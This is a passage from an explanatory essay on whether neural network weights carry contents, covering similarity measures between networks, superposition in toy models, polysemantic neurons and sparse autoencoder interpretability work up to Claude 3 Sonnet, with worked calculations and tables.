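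Like clean erasure, this depends on which items we take the network to hold. We can't tell whether the matrix memory holds items 1 and 2 or items A and B by studying how it learns, because the matrix will respond the same way to every future lesson whichever pair we say it holds.

Learning also raises the question of when weights acquire contents. Stich describes how Clark contrasts network learning with an older theory of concept learning, on which a learner starts with a fixed stock of concepts, such as green and square, and tests combinations of them. A network can start with random weights, which represent nothing, and end with representations it could not express before. Stich asks when in training the network begins to represent a pattern, whether it does so by degrees, and how it could ever misrepresent one.

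O'Brien and Opie can answer part of this, because a resemblance can grow gradually during training. Misrepresentation is harder for them to explain. A fan-in that matches red badly may match orange well, and resemblance alone gives no reason to call it an inaccurate representation of red instead of an accurate one of orange. If it is about red because training adjusted it to help pick out red cards, then its content depends partly on its history, which was set aside in the defence of items A and B.

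### Networks that believe the same thing

If weights do have contents, it is a further question whether two networks can share one. Ramsey and colleagues argued in 1990 that networks which store "Dogs have fur" need not have anything in common that could make them a scientific kind. Their argument uses the idea of a projectable predicate, which lets us generalise from known cases to new ones. "Made of copper" is projectable, unlike "in Ani's left pocket", because if several copper wires conduct electricity, we can expect the next one to do so.

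Both common sense and psychology treat predicates about beliefs as projectable. People who believe that snow in the mountains delays the train will typically expect a delay when they learn that it has snowed there, however different they are otherwise. In memory experiments, psychologists tell subjects that the policeman arrested the hippie, assume that each will remember it with a certain probability, and treat those who do as a natural group.

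Networks A and B both store "Dogs have fur", although their weights differ widely. Training on a few more or fewer propositions would produce a third network that differs from A and B as much as they differ from each other, and this could be repeated indefinitely. Ramsey and colleagues, who credit the argument to Jerry Fodor, conclude that these networks have no projectable features in common that can be described in connectionist theory. The networks would be a "chaotically disjunctive set" in that theory, whereas people who believe that dogs have fur are a kind according to common sense.

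The premise that the weights differ is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Imagine a second Clouseau who stores the same two beliefs with other codes. His pattern for the train is $(1, 1, -1, -1)/2$, with the output $(1, -1)$, and his pattern for the hotel is $(1, -1, -1, 1)/2$, with the output $(1, 1)$. The same storage rule gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{where the first Clouseau has}\qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

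The correlation between the two sets of eight weights is exactly zero. Yet each matrix turns its owner's pattern for the train into an output with a 1 on the first unit, the code for "the butler is lying", and does the same for the hotel. Two such memories have something in common that simple matrix algebra can describe once we know which patterns correspond.

Ramsey and colleagues could object that the phrase "pattern for the train" identifies patterns by what they represent. Their claim was about what connectionist theory can describe in its own terms, so answering them requires a way to match patterns between networks without first assuming what the patterns mean.

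### Comparing distances

Fodor and Ernest Lepore had made the same objection to Paul Churchland, who held that the content of a concept is its position in activation space. Two positions seem comparable only if the spaces have the same axes, and deciding whether two axes mean the same thing raises the original problem again. Laakso and Cottrell reply in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) that the axes don't matter if we compare the distances between positions within each space. They developed the proposal further in *Content and cluster analysis* (2000).

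The method is to present the same inputs to both networks, measure the distance between the hidden-layer patterns for every pair of inputs within each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. With 627 inputs, each list has 196,251 entries. Rotating, shifting or uniformly stretching either space does not change the result, and the networks may have different numbers of hidden units.

Laakso and Cottrell applied the method to the colour task that O'Brien and Opie later borrowed. In their first experiment, they trained five networks, each with three hidden units, on each of four input codes, which they compare to the different senses of four species. Three of the codes were based on reflected light at 12 wavelengths, written as decimals, as binary digits or as smooth bumps of activity over several units. The fourth gave each card only a three-digit serial number. Correlations were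 above 0.87 between networks with the same code and above 0.8 between networks with different codes based on the spectra.

The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Those with three to ten, all trained on the full spectra, had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another but only 0.23 with the arrangement of the inputs. So they had reorganised the input rather than merely copying it, and had done so in much the same way.

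Agreement across "species" was weaker than it appears from these figures. The codes based on decimals and bumps were almost perfectly correlated with each other before any training, and the binary code had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. The serial numbers were the best test because they were almost unrelated to the other codes. Networks trained on them agreed less with the rest in the first experiment, and in the second their correlation with networks trained on the spectra was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the low figure to shorter training.

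A high overall correlation may also mean only that the networks sort their inputs into the same classes. Townsend trained networks to recognise people in photographs and compared the networks in three ways: by the distances between all photographs, between the average patterns for each person, and between photographs of the same person.

| Hidden units | Photographs | All photographs | Averages for each person | Within one person |
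|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 people, 8 each | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 80 | 15 people, 11 each | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 5 to 25 | 10 people, 8 each | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 5 to 25 | 15 people, 11 each | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks agreed well overall but hardly at all on which people were near which. Distances in two networks can be highly correlated even if the networks agree only on who is in each picture. For example, eighty photographs of ten people make 3,160 pairs, of which 280 show the same person twice. Suppose that in both networks distances between different people are on average 1 unit longer than distances between photographs of one person, and that all other variation is random, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The correlation is then about 0.83. For colours, Townsend found that the networks also arranged the class averages in very similar ways, which matched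 human judgements of colour.

Laakso and Cottrell's reply to Fodor and Lepore still succeeds in one respect. Networks with very different weights can share an arrangement of distances between patterns, and one can describe that arrangement without saying what any pattern means. The arrangement is also a lasting property, since each network is disposed to produce it whether or not it is processing anything. But it belongs to a whole set of items. Laakso and Cottrell accept that the content of each pattern depends on its relations to the others, so "Dogs have fur" would get its content from its place among everything else the network can represent. One could compare a single item using only its distances to the rest, but the score would still depend on which other items one included.

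These experiments also don't show that the shared property is projectable. It would be projectable only if networks with similar arrangements were alike in further ways, such as making the same mistakes on new inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn against assuming this. They show that representational similarity analysis, a close relative of the distance method, can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanism when they compare complex systems such as brains and networks.

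### Same features, different scores

A low score is also hard to interpret when networks represent more features than they have neurons. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) studied three measures, including representational similarity analysis and linear centered kernel alignment (the de facto standard in machine learning, according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*). They assumed that each feature has a direction in activation space, that the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that a layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the features present.

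Under these assumptions, both measures depend only on how far each network's feature directions overlap with one another. If $G_{ij}$ is the dot product of the directions for features $i$ and $j$, the score for networks $a$ and $b$ is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_{ij} G^a_{ij}\,G^b_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (G^a_{ij})^2\;\sum_{ij} (G^b_{ij})^2}}.$$

For example, suppose two networks each represent dogs, cats and fish with two neurons, using directions of length 1. The first uses (1, 0) for dogs and (0, 1) for cats, and puts fish halfway between them. The second uses (1, 0) for dogs and (0, 1) for fish, and puts cats halfway between them. If only one animal appears at a time, either network's activations are enough to tell which it is. The two networks represent the same three features, but their score is 4/5, not 1.

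With many features and few neurons, the score can fall almost to zero. For randomly chosen directions, the derivation gives about $m/(m+n+1)$ for $m$ neurons and $n$ features. Two networks that represent the same 1,000 features with 100 neurons each would score about 0.09.

Liu and colleagues also found that the scores can rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. In their simulations, a pair that shared only some features could score higher than a pair that shared all of them, if the second pair included a more compressed network. By their formulas, for example, a network that represents 1,000 features in 450 neurons scores about 0.20 with a network that represents the same features in 150 neurons, but about 0.22 with one that has 450 neurons and shares only 700 of the features.

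These calculations assume that the two networks' directions are independent, which may not be true of real networks trained on the same task. Townsend's smaller face networks partly fit the theory, because their arrangements of the same people matched each other much less closely than the larger networks' did. But some of the smaller networks had more hidden units than people to recognise, so a lack of space can't fully explain their low scores.

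Liu and colleagues regard the difference between the two animal networks as a difference in encoding, because both networks have the same features. For Churchland, and for Laakso and Cottrell, it would be a difference in content, because cats are closer to dogs in the second network than in the first. The dispute is partly about which similarities the networks use. If a later layer in the second network treats cats as somewhat like dogs, perhaps by extending to cats something it has learned about dogs, the closeness affects what the network does. If later layers remove the overlap before using either feature, the closeness is only a side effect of fitting three features into two neurons.

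To compare features directly, Liu and colleagues separated them with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In simulations where the true features were known, this raised the scores substantially, and nearly to 1 when the autoencoder had learned from the true features. They also compared layers of two families of image-processing models, DINO and CLIP, on 50,000 photographs. In most of the 630 pairs of layers, one layer's separated features predicted the other layer's activations better than the first layer's raw activations did.

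The evidence from real models is weaker than the evidence from simulations. Liu and colleagues trained the autoencoders for each pair of layers together, partly to reconstruct one layer's activations from the other layer's features. This training should improve prediction whether or not the layers already shared those features. Training the autoencoders separately would avoid this problem, but separate training runs can produce different dictionaries even for the same network.

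Finding shared features would still not show that two networks share the belief that dogs have fur. Both could have a direction for dogs and a direction for fur, while only one had learned to connect them. To compare the stored belief, one would have to find both directions in each network and test whether its weights lead from the dog direction to the fur direction, as with the two Clouseaus, whose codes were known in advance.

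## How a network represents more features than it has neurons

To look for a dog direction and a fur direction is to assume, as Liu and colleagues did, that a layer's activations are a sum of feature directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis. If feature $i$ has the direction $w_i$ and the strength $x_i$, the activation vector is

$$h = x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + \dots + x_nw_n.$$

Networks that turn words into vectors provide well-known evidence that features are represented as directions. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason to expect directions. Each neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which can pick out a direction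 in one step.

A feature is hard to define, and *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people can understand, which would leave out a chemical structure that a protein-folding network discovered before chemists did. The third, which the paper adopts for the time being, counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This definition is slightly circular, as the paper acknowledges, and it makes the contents of a small network depend on what some larger network would do. The problem doesn't arise in the paper's experiments, because the researchers chose the features themselves.

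### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

A layer of 10,000 neurons has room for only 10,000 directions at right angles. But if any two directions may overlap by up to 0.1, which allows angles between about 84 and 96 degrees, it has room for tens of billions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a short proof that uses random directions:

1. Make each direction a list of $m$ entries, one per neuron, each $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ at random. Every such list has length 1.
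2. The dot product of two directions is then a sum of $m$ terms, each $+1/m$ or $-1/m$ at random. The terms mostly cancel. For 10,000 neurons the sum is typically about 0.01, and the chance that it exceeds $\mu$ in size is at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$.
3. Among $n$ directions there are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps too much is below $n^2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. If this is no more than 1, at least one choice of directions must work.

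The last step allows up to $e^{m\mu^2/4}$ directions. With $m = 10{,}000$ neurons and $\mu = 0.1$, that is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. The number grows exponentially with $m$, but the formula is only useful when $m$ is large. With 100 neurons and the same $\mu$, it gives about 1.3 directions.

A layer may represent a very large number of features, but only if very few are active at once, because small overlaps add up. If $k$ features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, the interference in reading any one feature can approach $k\mu$. Suppose we tolerate an error of 0.5. With five active features, overlaps can be as large as 0.1, which allows the 72 billion directions. With ten, overlaps can be no larger than 0.05, the exponent falls from 25 to 6.25, and the proof guarantees only 518 directions, far fewer than the 10,000 available at right angles.

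### A network with known features

These calculations show that there is room for extra features, and Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would make a network use it. They built a toy model, a network too simple for practical use, in which each of $n$ input units carries one feature. A feature has strength 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random strength between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the $n$ strengths into $m$ neurons and then recover them:

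$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Wx + b).$$

ReLU is the common activation function that sets negative numbers to zero. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $w_i$, and the entries of $W^{\mathsf T}W$ are the dot products between directions. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error about feature $i$ costs.

Without the ReLU, the network never gains by representing more than $m$ features, so it keeps the $m$ most important ones. The ReLU changes this when features are sparse. With five features of varying importance and two neurons, Elhage and colleagues obtained three different arrangements:

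- When features were dense, the two most important had directions at right angles, and the network dropped the other three.
- At 80% sparsity, the four most important formed two pairs, with the directions in each pair exactly opposite.
- At 90% sparsity, all five directions formed a pentagon.

Two features sharing one neuron show why opposite directions work. If their directions are 1 and −1, then $h = x_1 - x_2$. When feature 1 occurs alone, the reading for feature 2 is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The code fails only when both features occur. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the average squared error in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* for features that are either on or off, each on with probability $p$. Ignoring the second feature gives an error of $p$, while sharing the neuron gives $2p^2$. At $p = 0.1$, the errors are 0.1 and 0.02.

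Now suppose that an error about feature 2 adds only $I$ times as much to the loss as an error about feature 1. Ignoring feature 2 gives a loss of $Ip$ and sharing gives a loss of $(1+I)p^2$, so sharing is better when $p$ is below $I/(1+I)$. This threshold is a half if the features are equally important, and one eleventh if the second is a tenth as important. At the threshold, the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change and found it in trained networks as well as in calculations. Shi and colleagues report an exact calculation for the model without a bias, which adds another arrangement. When both features are common and important, their directions can coincide, and the neuron then represents the two without distinguishing them.

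A network can also represent several features with the same neurons and still leave some features out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls this "partial representation" and uses "full representation" only for networks that keep every feature.

### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself by its feature dimensionality,

$$D_i = \frac{(w_i\cdot w_i)^2}{(w_1\cdot w_i)^2 + \dots + (w_n\cdot w_i)^2}.$$

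The numerator is the square of the direction's overlap with itself. The denominator is the sum of its squared overlaps with all the directions, including itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and a feature the network has dropped counts as 0.

In a regular pentagon of unit directions, each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. The overlaps are cos 72° = 0.309 and cos 144° = −0.809, so

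$$D = \frac{1}{1 + 2(0.309)^2 + 2(0.809)^2} = \frac{1}{2.5} = \frac25.$$

When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons, the dimensionalities clustered at a few such fractions.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
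| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In large networks, the features formed many small arrangements at right angles to one another. For example, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle, with a dimensionality of 2/3 per feature, and an opposite pair, with 1/2 per feature, instead of getting 3/5 each. The dimensionalities can never add up to more than the number of neurons, and *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that trained toy models come close to that limit. It also proves that if a model reaches the limit, its features must fall into groups whose directions are evenly spread.

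Elhage and colleagues thought these shapes might be "too elegant to be true" of networks in general, and *Alternative Models of Superposition* gives reason to agree. It describes the same kind of experiment with a loss that counts only errors about features that are present. Dozens of features then fit into two dimensions, even without a ReLU. The pentagon therefore depends on a loss that penalizes false alarms as much as misses.

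### One state, two contents

The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Its features are numbered 1 to 5 in order around it, their directions are unit vectors, and every bias is −0.309, which is just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbouring features.

| Features present | Weighted sums before the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309) | (0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
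| 1 and 2 | (1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 3 | (0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2, at strength 0.618 | (0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0) |

When feature 1 occurs alone, the network identifies it correctly but outputs it at reduced strength, and a feature weaker than 0.309 would produce no output. Trained networks compensate for the reduced strength with longer directions. Making each direction about 1.2 long and the bias −0.447 restores the output to 1, though weak features still produce no output.

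The network can identify two neighbouring features when they occur together, but not features 1 and 3. Their directions add up to 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, so the two neurons are in exactly the state that feature 2 produces at strength 0.618. The network then outputs feature 2, which is absent. No later layer could correct this error from these activations alone.

So the state of the neurons doesn't determine what they represent. Feature 2 is the right reading because features are assumed to be sparse. If each feature occurs 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one feature and only about 1% contain exactly two features that are not neighbours. The assumption is implicit in the weights and biases, because this arrangement gave the lowest loss when the network was trained on sparse data.

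The values that features can take also matter. If every strength were 0 or 1, the 32 possible combinations would give 31 different states, because only "all five" and "none" would coincide. Features 1 and 3 together would still point in the direction of feature 2, but their combined vector would be shorter than feature 2's. A reader with a lookup table could use that difference to identify the pair. The network above would still decode it incorrectly, because its threshold treats a short vector as a weak feature.

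*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with colours. Red, green and blue have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Red at strength 1/3 gives the same vector as a salmon colour with red at 1 and green and blue each at 2/3. If at most two of the three may occur together, every vector represents only one colour, but salmon and white can no longer be represented.

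This is what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state represents whatever produces it, the pentagon's state represents "feature 2, or 1 together with 3", and the network has made no mistake. Calling the output wrong, as seems natural, requires a reason to exclude the second cause from what the state represents. Training provides one, because the weights formed mainly in response to inputs with single features. But the boundary isn't sharp, since training data of this kind include some inputs with features 1 and 3 together.

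### Polysemantic neurons

Both neurons in the pentagon are polysemantic: each responds to several unrelated features. Superposition was meant to explain polysemantic neurons, and the two are easy to confuse. The rotated code that Olah set aside as trivial, with features in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), has two polysemantic neurons but no superposition. Rotating that code could give each feature its own neuron, but no rotation could do this for the pentagon's five features, because there are only two neurons.

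Neurons can also become polysemantic without a shortage of space. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small network that multiplies two numbers. A natural method is to square $x+y$ and $x-y$ and take the difference, so the network's neurons respond to mixtures of $x$ and $y$ even though there are more neurons than inputs. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which random starting weights favoured the same neuron for two features, and training kept both features on that neuron even though each could have had its own.

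The same post reports that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote short explanations for some 307,000 neurons in the older GPT-2, but only 5,203 of them captured over half of their neuron's variation. This is weak evidence of superposition, because the same result could occur if the features were rotated relative to the neurons or if GPT-4 missed simple patterns. Establishing superposition requires showing that more features can be recovered from a layer than it has neurons.

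In some layers it makes little sense to ask whether a neuron is polysemantic. The toy model applies no activation function to its hidden neurons, so we could rotate all its feature directions together, changing the mixture of features each neuron responds to, without changing the model's outputs. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has no privileged basis. When they added a ReLU to the hidden neurons, features began to line up with individual neurons. In networks with ten features and five neurons, some neurons represented one feature and others represented several, and more neurons represented several as the features became sparser.

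### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition without mentioning neurons. A set of features is in superposition if two conditions hold:

- Each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set.
- A single decoder can recover every feature from the activations, explaining at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its variance, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance chosen in advance.

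A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder, which only takes weighted sums and adds constants, is good enough. It is in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder is good enough, as with the opposite pair on one neuron. Shi and colleagues calculate that the ReLU decoder explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each on-off feature's variance, or 99% when $p = 0.01$, while the best linear decoder explains half, however rare the features are. A researcher who used only a linear probe might conclude that the network represented both features badly.

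The first condition rules out the rotated perpendicular code. But the definition still admits two features at 60 degrees in a plane, even though they don't outnumber the neurons. Shi and colleagues therefore also count the recoverable features per dimension. Only a count above 1 shows that a layer holds more features than neurons.

Linear superposition is possible when features are correlated. To study it, Prieto and colleagues trained the toy model on passages from Wikipedia, with the 10,000 most frequent words (apart from words like "the") as features. In a network with 1,000 neurons, the twelve months formed a circle, and seasonal words lay near their months. When "December" occurred in a passage, its overlap with "Christmas" raised the output for "Christmas", which was usually correct. Interference between correlated features can therefore help the network get the right answer. Elhage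 and colleagues had noticed that correlated features end up side by side when there is no room to keep them perpendicular, but they treated interference mainly as a problem.

This weakens the claim that each such feature is separate. If "Christmas" gets some of its strength from "December", removing the direction for "December" will weaken the reading of "Christmas". This interference reflects a relation between the features, as when someone who learns about chimpanzees revises an opinion about gorillas. In linear superposition, a linear decoder can recover the features only if they are largely predictable from one another, so the layer tracks little more independent variation than it has neurons, even when it represents many more features.

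### How many features can be present at once

The random construction needs a number of neurons proportional to $k^2\log n$ for $n$ features of which $k$ may be active at once. Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading cannot do much better with any choice of directions. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, needs only about $k\log(n/k)$ because it searches for the sparsest input that fits the activations. For a million features with 100 active, and ignoring constant factors, the formulas give about 138,000 neurons for linear reading and 920 for compressed sensing. A neuron in the next layer can't do this search, and according to Garg and colleagues, adding a bias and a ReLU to a linear reading does not reduce the order of growth.

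Their proof also separates the direction in which the network writes a feature from the direction along which a later layer reads it, which the toy model treats as the same. Suppose "happy" adds (1, 0) to the activations and "cat" adds (0.5, 0.866). Reading "happy" with the weights (1, −0.577) ignores "cat" completely, and reading "cat" with (0, 1.155) ignores "happy". A feature's reading direction only needs to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' writing directions. In an extreme construction, the writing directions of all the features almost coincide. A feature may therefore have two candidate directions, and someone looking for its vehicle has to say whether they mean what carries the feature or what responds to it. The two directions must nearly agree if all the directions have lengths near 1 and errors are small.

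Ivanitskiy and colleagues study when the toy model's own decoder can identify exactly which on-off features are present. If the feature directions have length 1, the decoder can correctly identify any combination of up to $k$ features when, for every feature, the sum of its $k$ largest positive overlaps and the absolute values of its $k-1$ most negative overlaps is less than 1. Positive overlaps can raise the reading of an absent feature, and negative overlaps can lower the reading of a present one. The condition ensures that a single threshold can still separate the two cases.

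In the pentagon, one active feature gives a sum of 0.309, which is safe. Two active features give 0.309 + 0.309 + 0.809 = 1.427, which is unsafe, as in the example of features 1 and 3. In the triangle, every overlap is −0.5, so two active features are safe but three are not. For 50 features in 25 dimensions, with overlaps all of size 1/7, the guarantee covers any three active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also show a combination of six that the decoder recovers correctly, so the worst-case guarantee understates how many features the decoder can usually recover.

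Their theorems describe the gap for large networks with well-spread directions. If every combination of active features has to work, the number active at once can grow only about as fast as $\sqrt m$. It can grow as fast as $m/\log n$ if the features occur at random and a small chance of failure is acceptable. With 10,000 neurons and a million features, and again ignoring constants, these rates give about 100 and 700 active features. A network trained on ordinary data only has to handle the combinations that occur, so the second figure is more relevant, although real features don't occur independently as the theorem assumes.

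### Training examples as features

A network can also use overlapping directions to store individual training examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy model with 10,000 features and two neurons on limited sets of examples. Each example contained about ten features, and they rescaled it to length 1.

With few examples, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the activation vectors for the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. Each of $T$ examples had a dimensionality of $2/T$, calculated with the same formula as for features. The corners can be close together because each lies further out in its own direction than any other corner does. With 20 examples, neighbours overlap by 0.951, so a threshold at that level leaves a signal of only 0.049. With perfect numerical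 precision, the number of examples would have no limit.

With 5,000 examples or more, the network represented five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. Between these two regimes, its error on new examples rose before it fell, a pattern called double descent. Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment and saw the same regimes, although his networks switched to representing features at about 20,000 examples. When he varied the sparsity, the switch came once each feature had appeared about ten times.

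A network can represent individual examples in the same space as features, so an example can displace a feature. In one of Jermyn's runs with 30,000 examples, repeating a single example five times was enough for it to replace one of the five features. The two neurons then represented four general features and one particular example in the same format.

These results bear on Sarah Robins's argument that superposed memory traces have no separate histories. In the networks with few examples, each example had its own corner, and so a vehicle with its own history, even though all the examples shared two neurons. With many examples, most corners disappeared and only regularities remained. Whether overlapping traces stay distinct therefore seems to depend on how much the system has to learn relative to the space it has, and not on superposition alone.

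Olah found a hint of the same thing in a slightly more realistic network, which has 512 hidden units and recognises handwritten digits. He measured a version of dimensionality for every training image. A few images scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones, and they tended to be odd-looking digits. He suggests that the network had memorised them as special cases but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

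### Shared neurons and shared weights

According to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), representing more features than dimensions is "impossible unless features share neuronal resources". That is close to van Gelder's definition of superposition. The arithmetic is also nearly the same. Reading feature $i$ in the toy model gives

$$\|w_i\|^2x_i + \sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j,$$

which has the form of the matrix memory's formula, with interference in proportion to overlap.

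In the matrix memory, however, the sum includes every stored item, whereas here an absent feature has $x_j = 0$ and contributes nothing. Sparsity therefore helps a lot when features share neurons, but making stored facts rarely relevant would not by itself free any weights.

The toy model's weights are also much less entangled than its activations. Each feature has its own column of $W$, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) treats these columns as the network's true separate mechanisms, since the network uses a column only when its feature is active. In the pentagon, we can delete feature 2 by setting two weights to zero. The output for each of the other features alone doesn't change, and features 1 and 3 together no longer produce a false positive for feature 2. We could also cleanly erase items 1 and 2 from the matrix memory, but only by changing all eight weights.

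The columns are separate because the experiment gives each feature its own input unit. A language model has no input unit for dogs or for being the capital of France. Its earlier layers have to compute such features from the text, and the same weights may help compute many of them.

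## Finding separate features in shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues chose the features for their toy models, but nobody has a list of the features in a language model. The model may still represent them in a hidden discrete code, the kind that Ramsey and colleagues conceded would undermine their case. Since 2023, interpretability researchers have looked for such a code in the activations of language models, at first by training a second network to find it and more recently by examining single neurons again.

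### The sparse autoencoder

The second network is a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Liu and colleagues used to separate features. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. For $n$ features,

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + c_i),\qquad \hat x = b + f_1d_1 + \dots + f_nd_n.$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction, a vector of length 1. The weights $e_i$ read the feature from the activations, so each feature has separate directions for reading and writing, as in Garg and colleagues' proof. The biases $c_i$ and $b$ are constants. The dictionary usually has more directions than the activation space has dimensions, since the aim is to find features in superposition.

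Training minimises the average of

$$L = \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + \dots + f_n).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce the activations perfectly using directions that represent nothing in particular, such as two opposite directions for each neuron. The autoencoder would use hardly any features and reconstruct the activations badly if the penalty were too large.

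Even a correct dictionary gives slightly wrong readings. If a single feature is present at strength $s$, the loss $(s-f)^2+\lambda f$ is lowest when the autoencoder's reading $f$ is $s-\lambda/2$, or 0 if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 is read as 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 is read as 0.

The penalty also affects which description the autoencoder learns to use when more than one fits. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 together put the two neurons in the same state as feature 2 at strength 0.618. An autoencoder with the five correct directions could describe that state either way without error. The penalty is $2\lambda$ for the first description and $0.618\lambda$ for the second, so training favours feature 2. The autoencoder therefore makes the same mistake as the pentagon network when features 1 and 3 are active.

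There are more powerful ways to learn a dictionary than an autoencoder. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) preferred the autoencoder partly because its encoder performs about the same kind of calculation as a layer of the model, while a more powerful method might recover features that the model itself cannot access. Such features might meet the information condition but could never meet the use condition.

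Bricken and colleagues had also tried to avoid the search by training networks without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they use an example with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct token.

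- If the neuron fires only for A, the network is certain about A and has to guess among the other three. The average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3$, or about 0.82.
- If it fires for A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron, which is in the same state for A and B, so no autoencoder could separate them afterwards. A polysemantic neuron's activity may reflect a hidden discrete code, but the distinction between the features may also have been lost.

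### From 512 neurons to a commercial model

The 2023 study used a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, with a single layer of 512 hidden neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the study's scale, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

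Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from this layer. The dictionaries ranged from 512 features to 131,072 (256 per neuron), and the researchers studied one with 4,096 most closely. They wanted to describe what activates a feature and how it affects the output, and they wanted the two descriptions to agree. The autoencoder learned only from the activations, so a feature's effect on the output was an independent check. They argue that the typical feature passed this check, and that the features together account for a substantial part of what the layer does. They took no position on whether the model is fundamentally made of features or features are just a convenient description.

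Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic. They took activations from halfway through the model's running total, which researchers call the residual stream. The three dictionaries were much larger:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
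| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

A feature counted as dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, so a working feature for something very rare could also count as dead. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, even with the largest dictionary.

Many of the features were abstract. Some responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to pictures even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. One was active for both insecure code and discussions of it. One would expect this generality from a vehicle for a concept rather than a detector for certain words.

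But the reconstruction left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and that remainder may matter more than its size suggests. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from replacing a language model's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time. The model usually predicted only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that this seemed true but that converting the damage into computing power is hard to do well.

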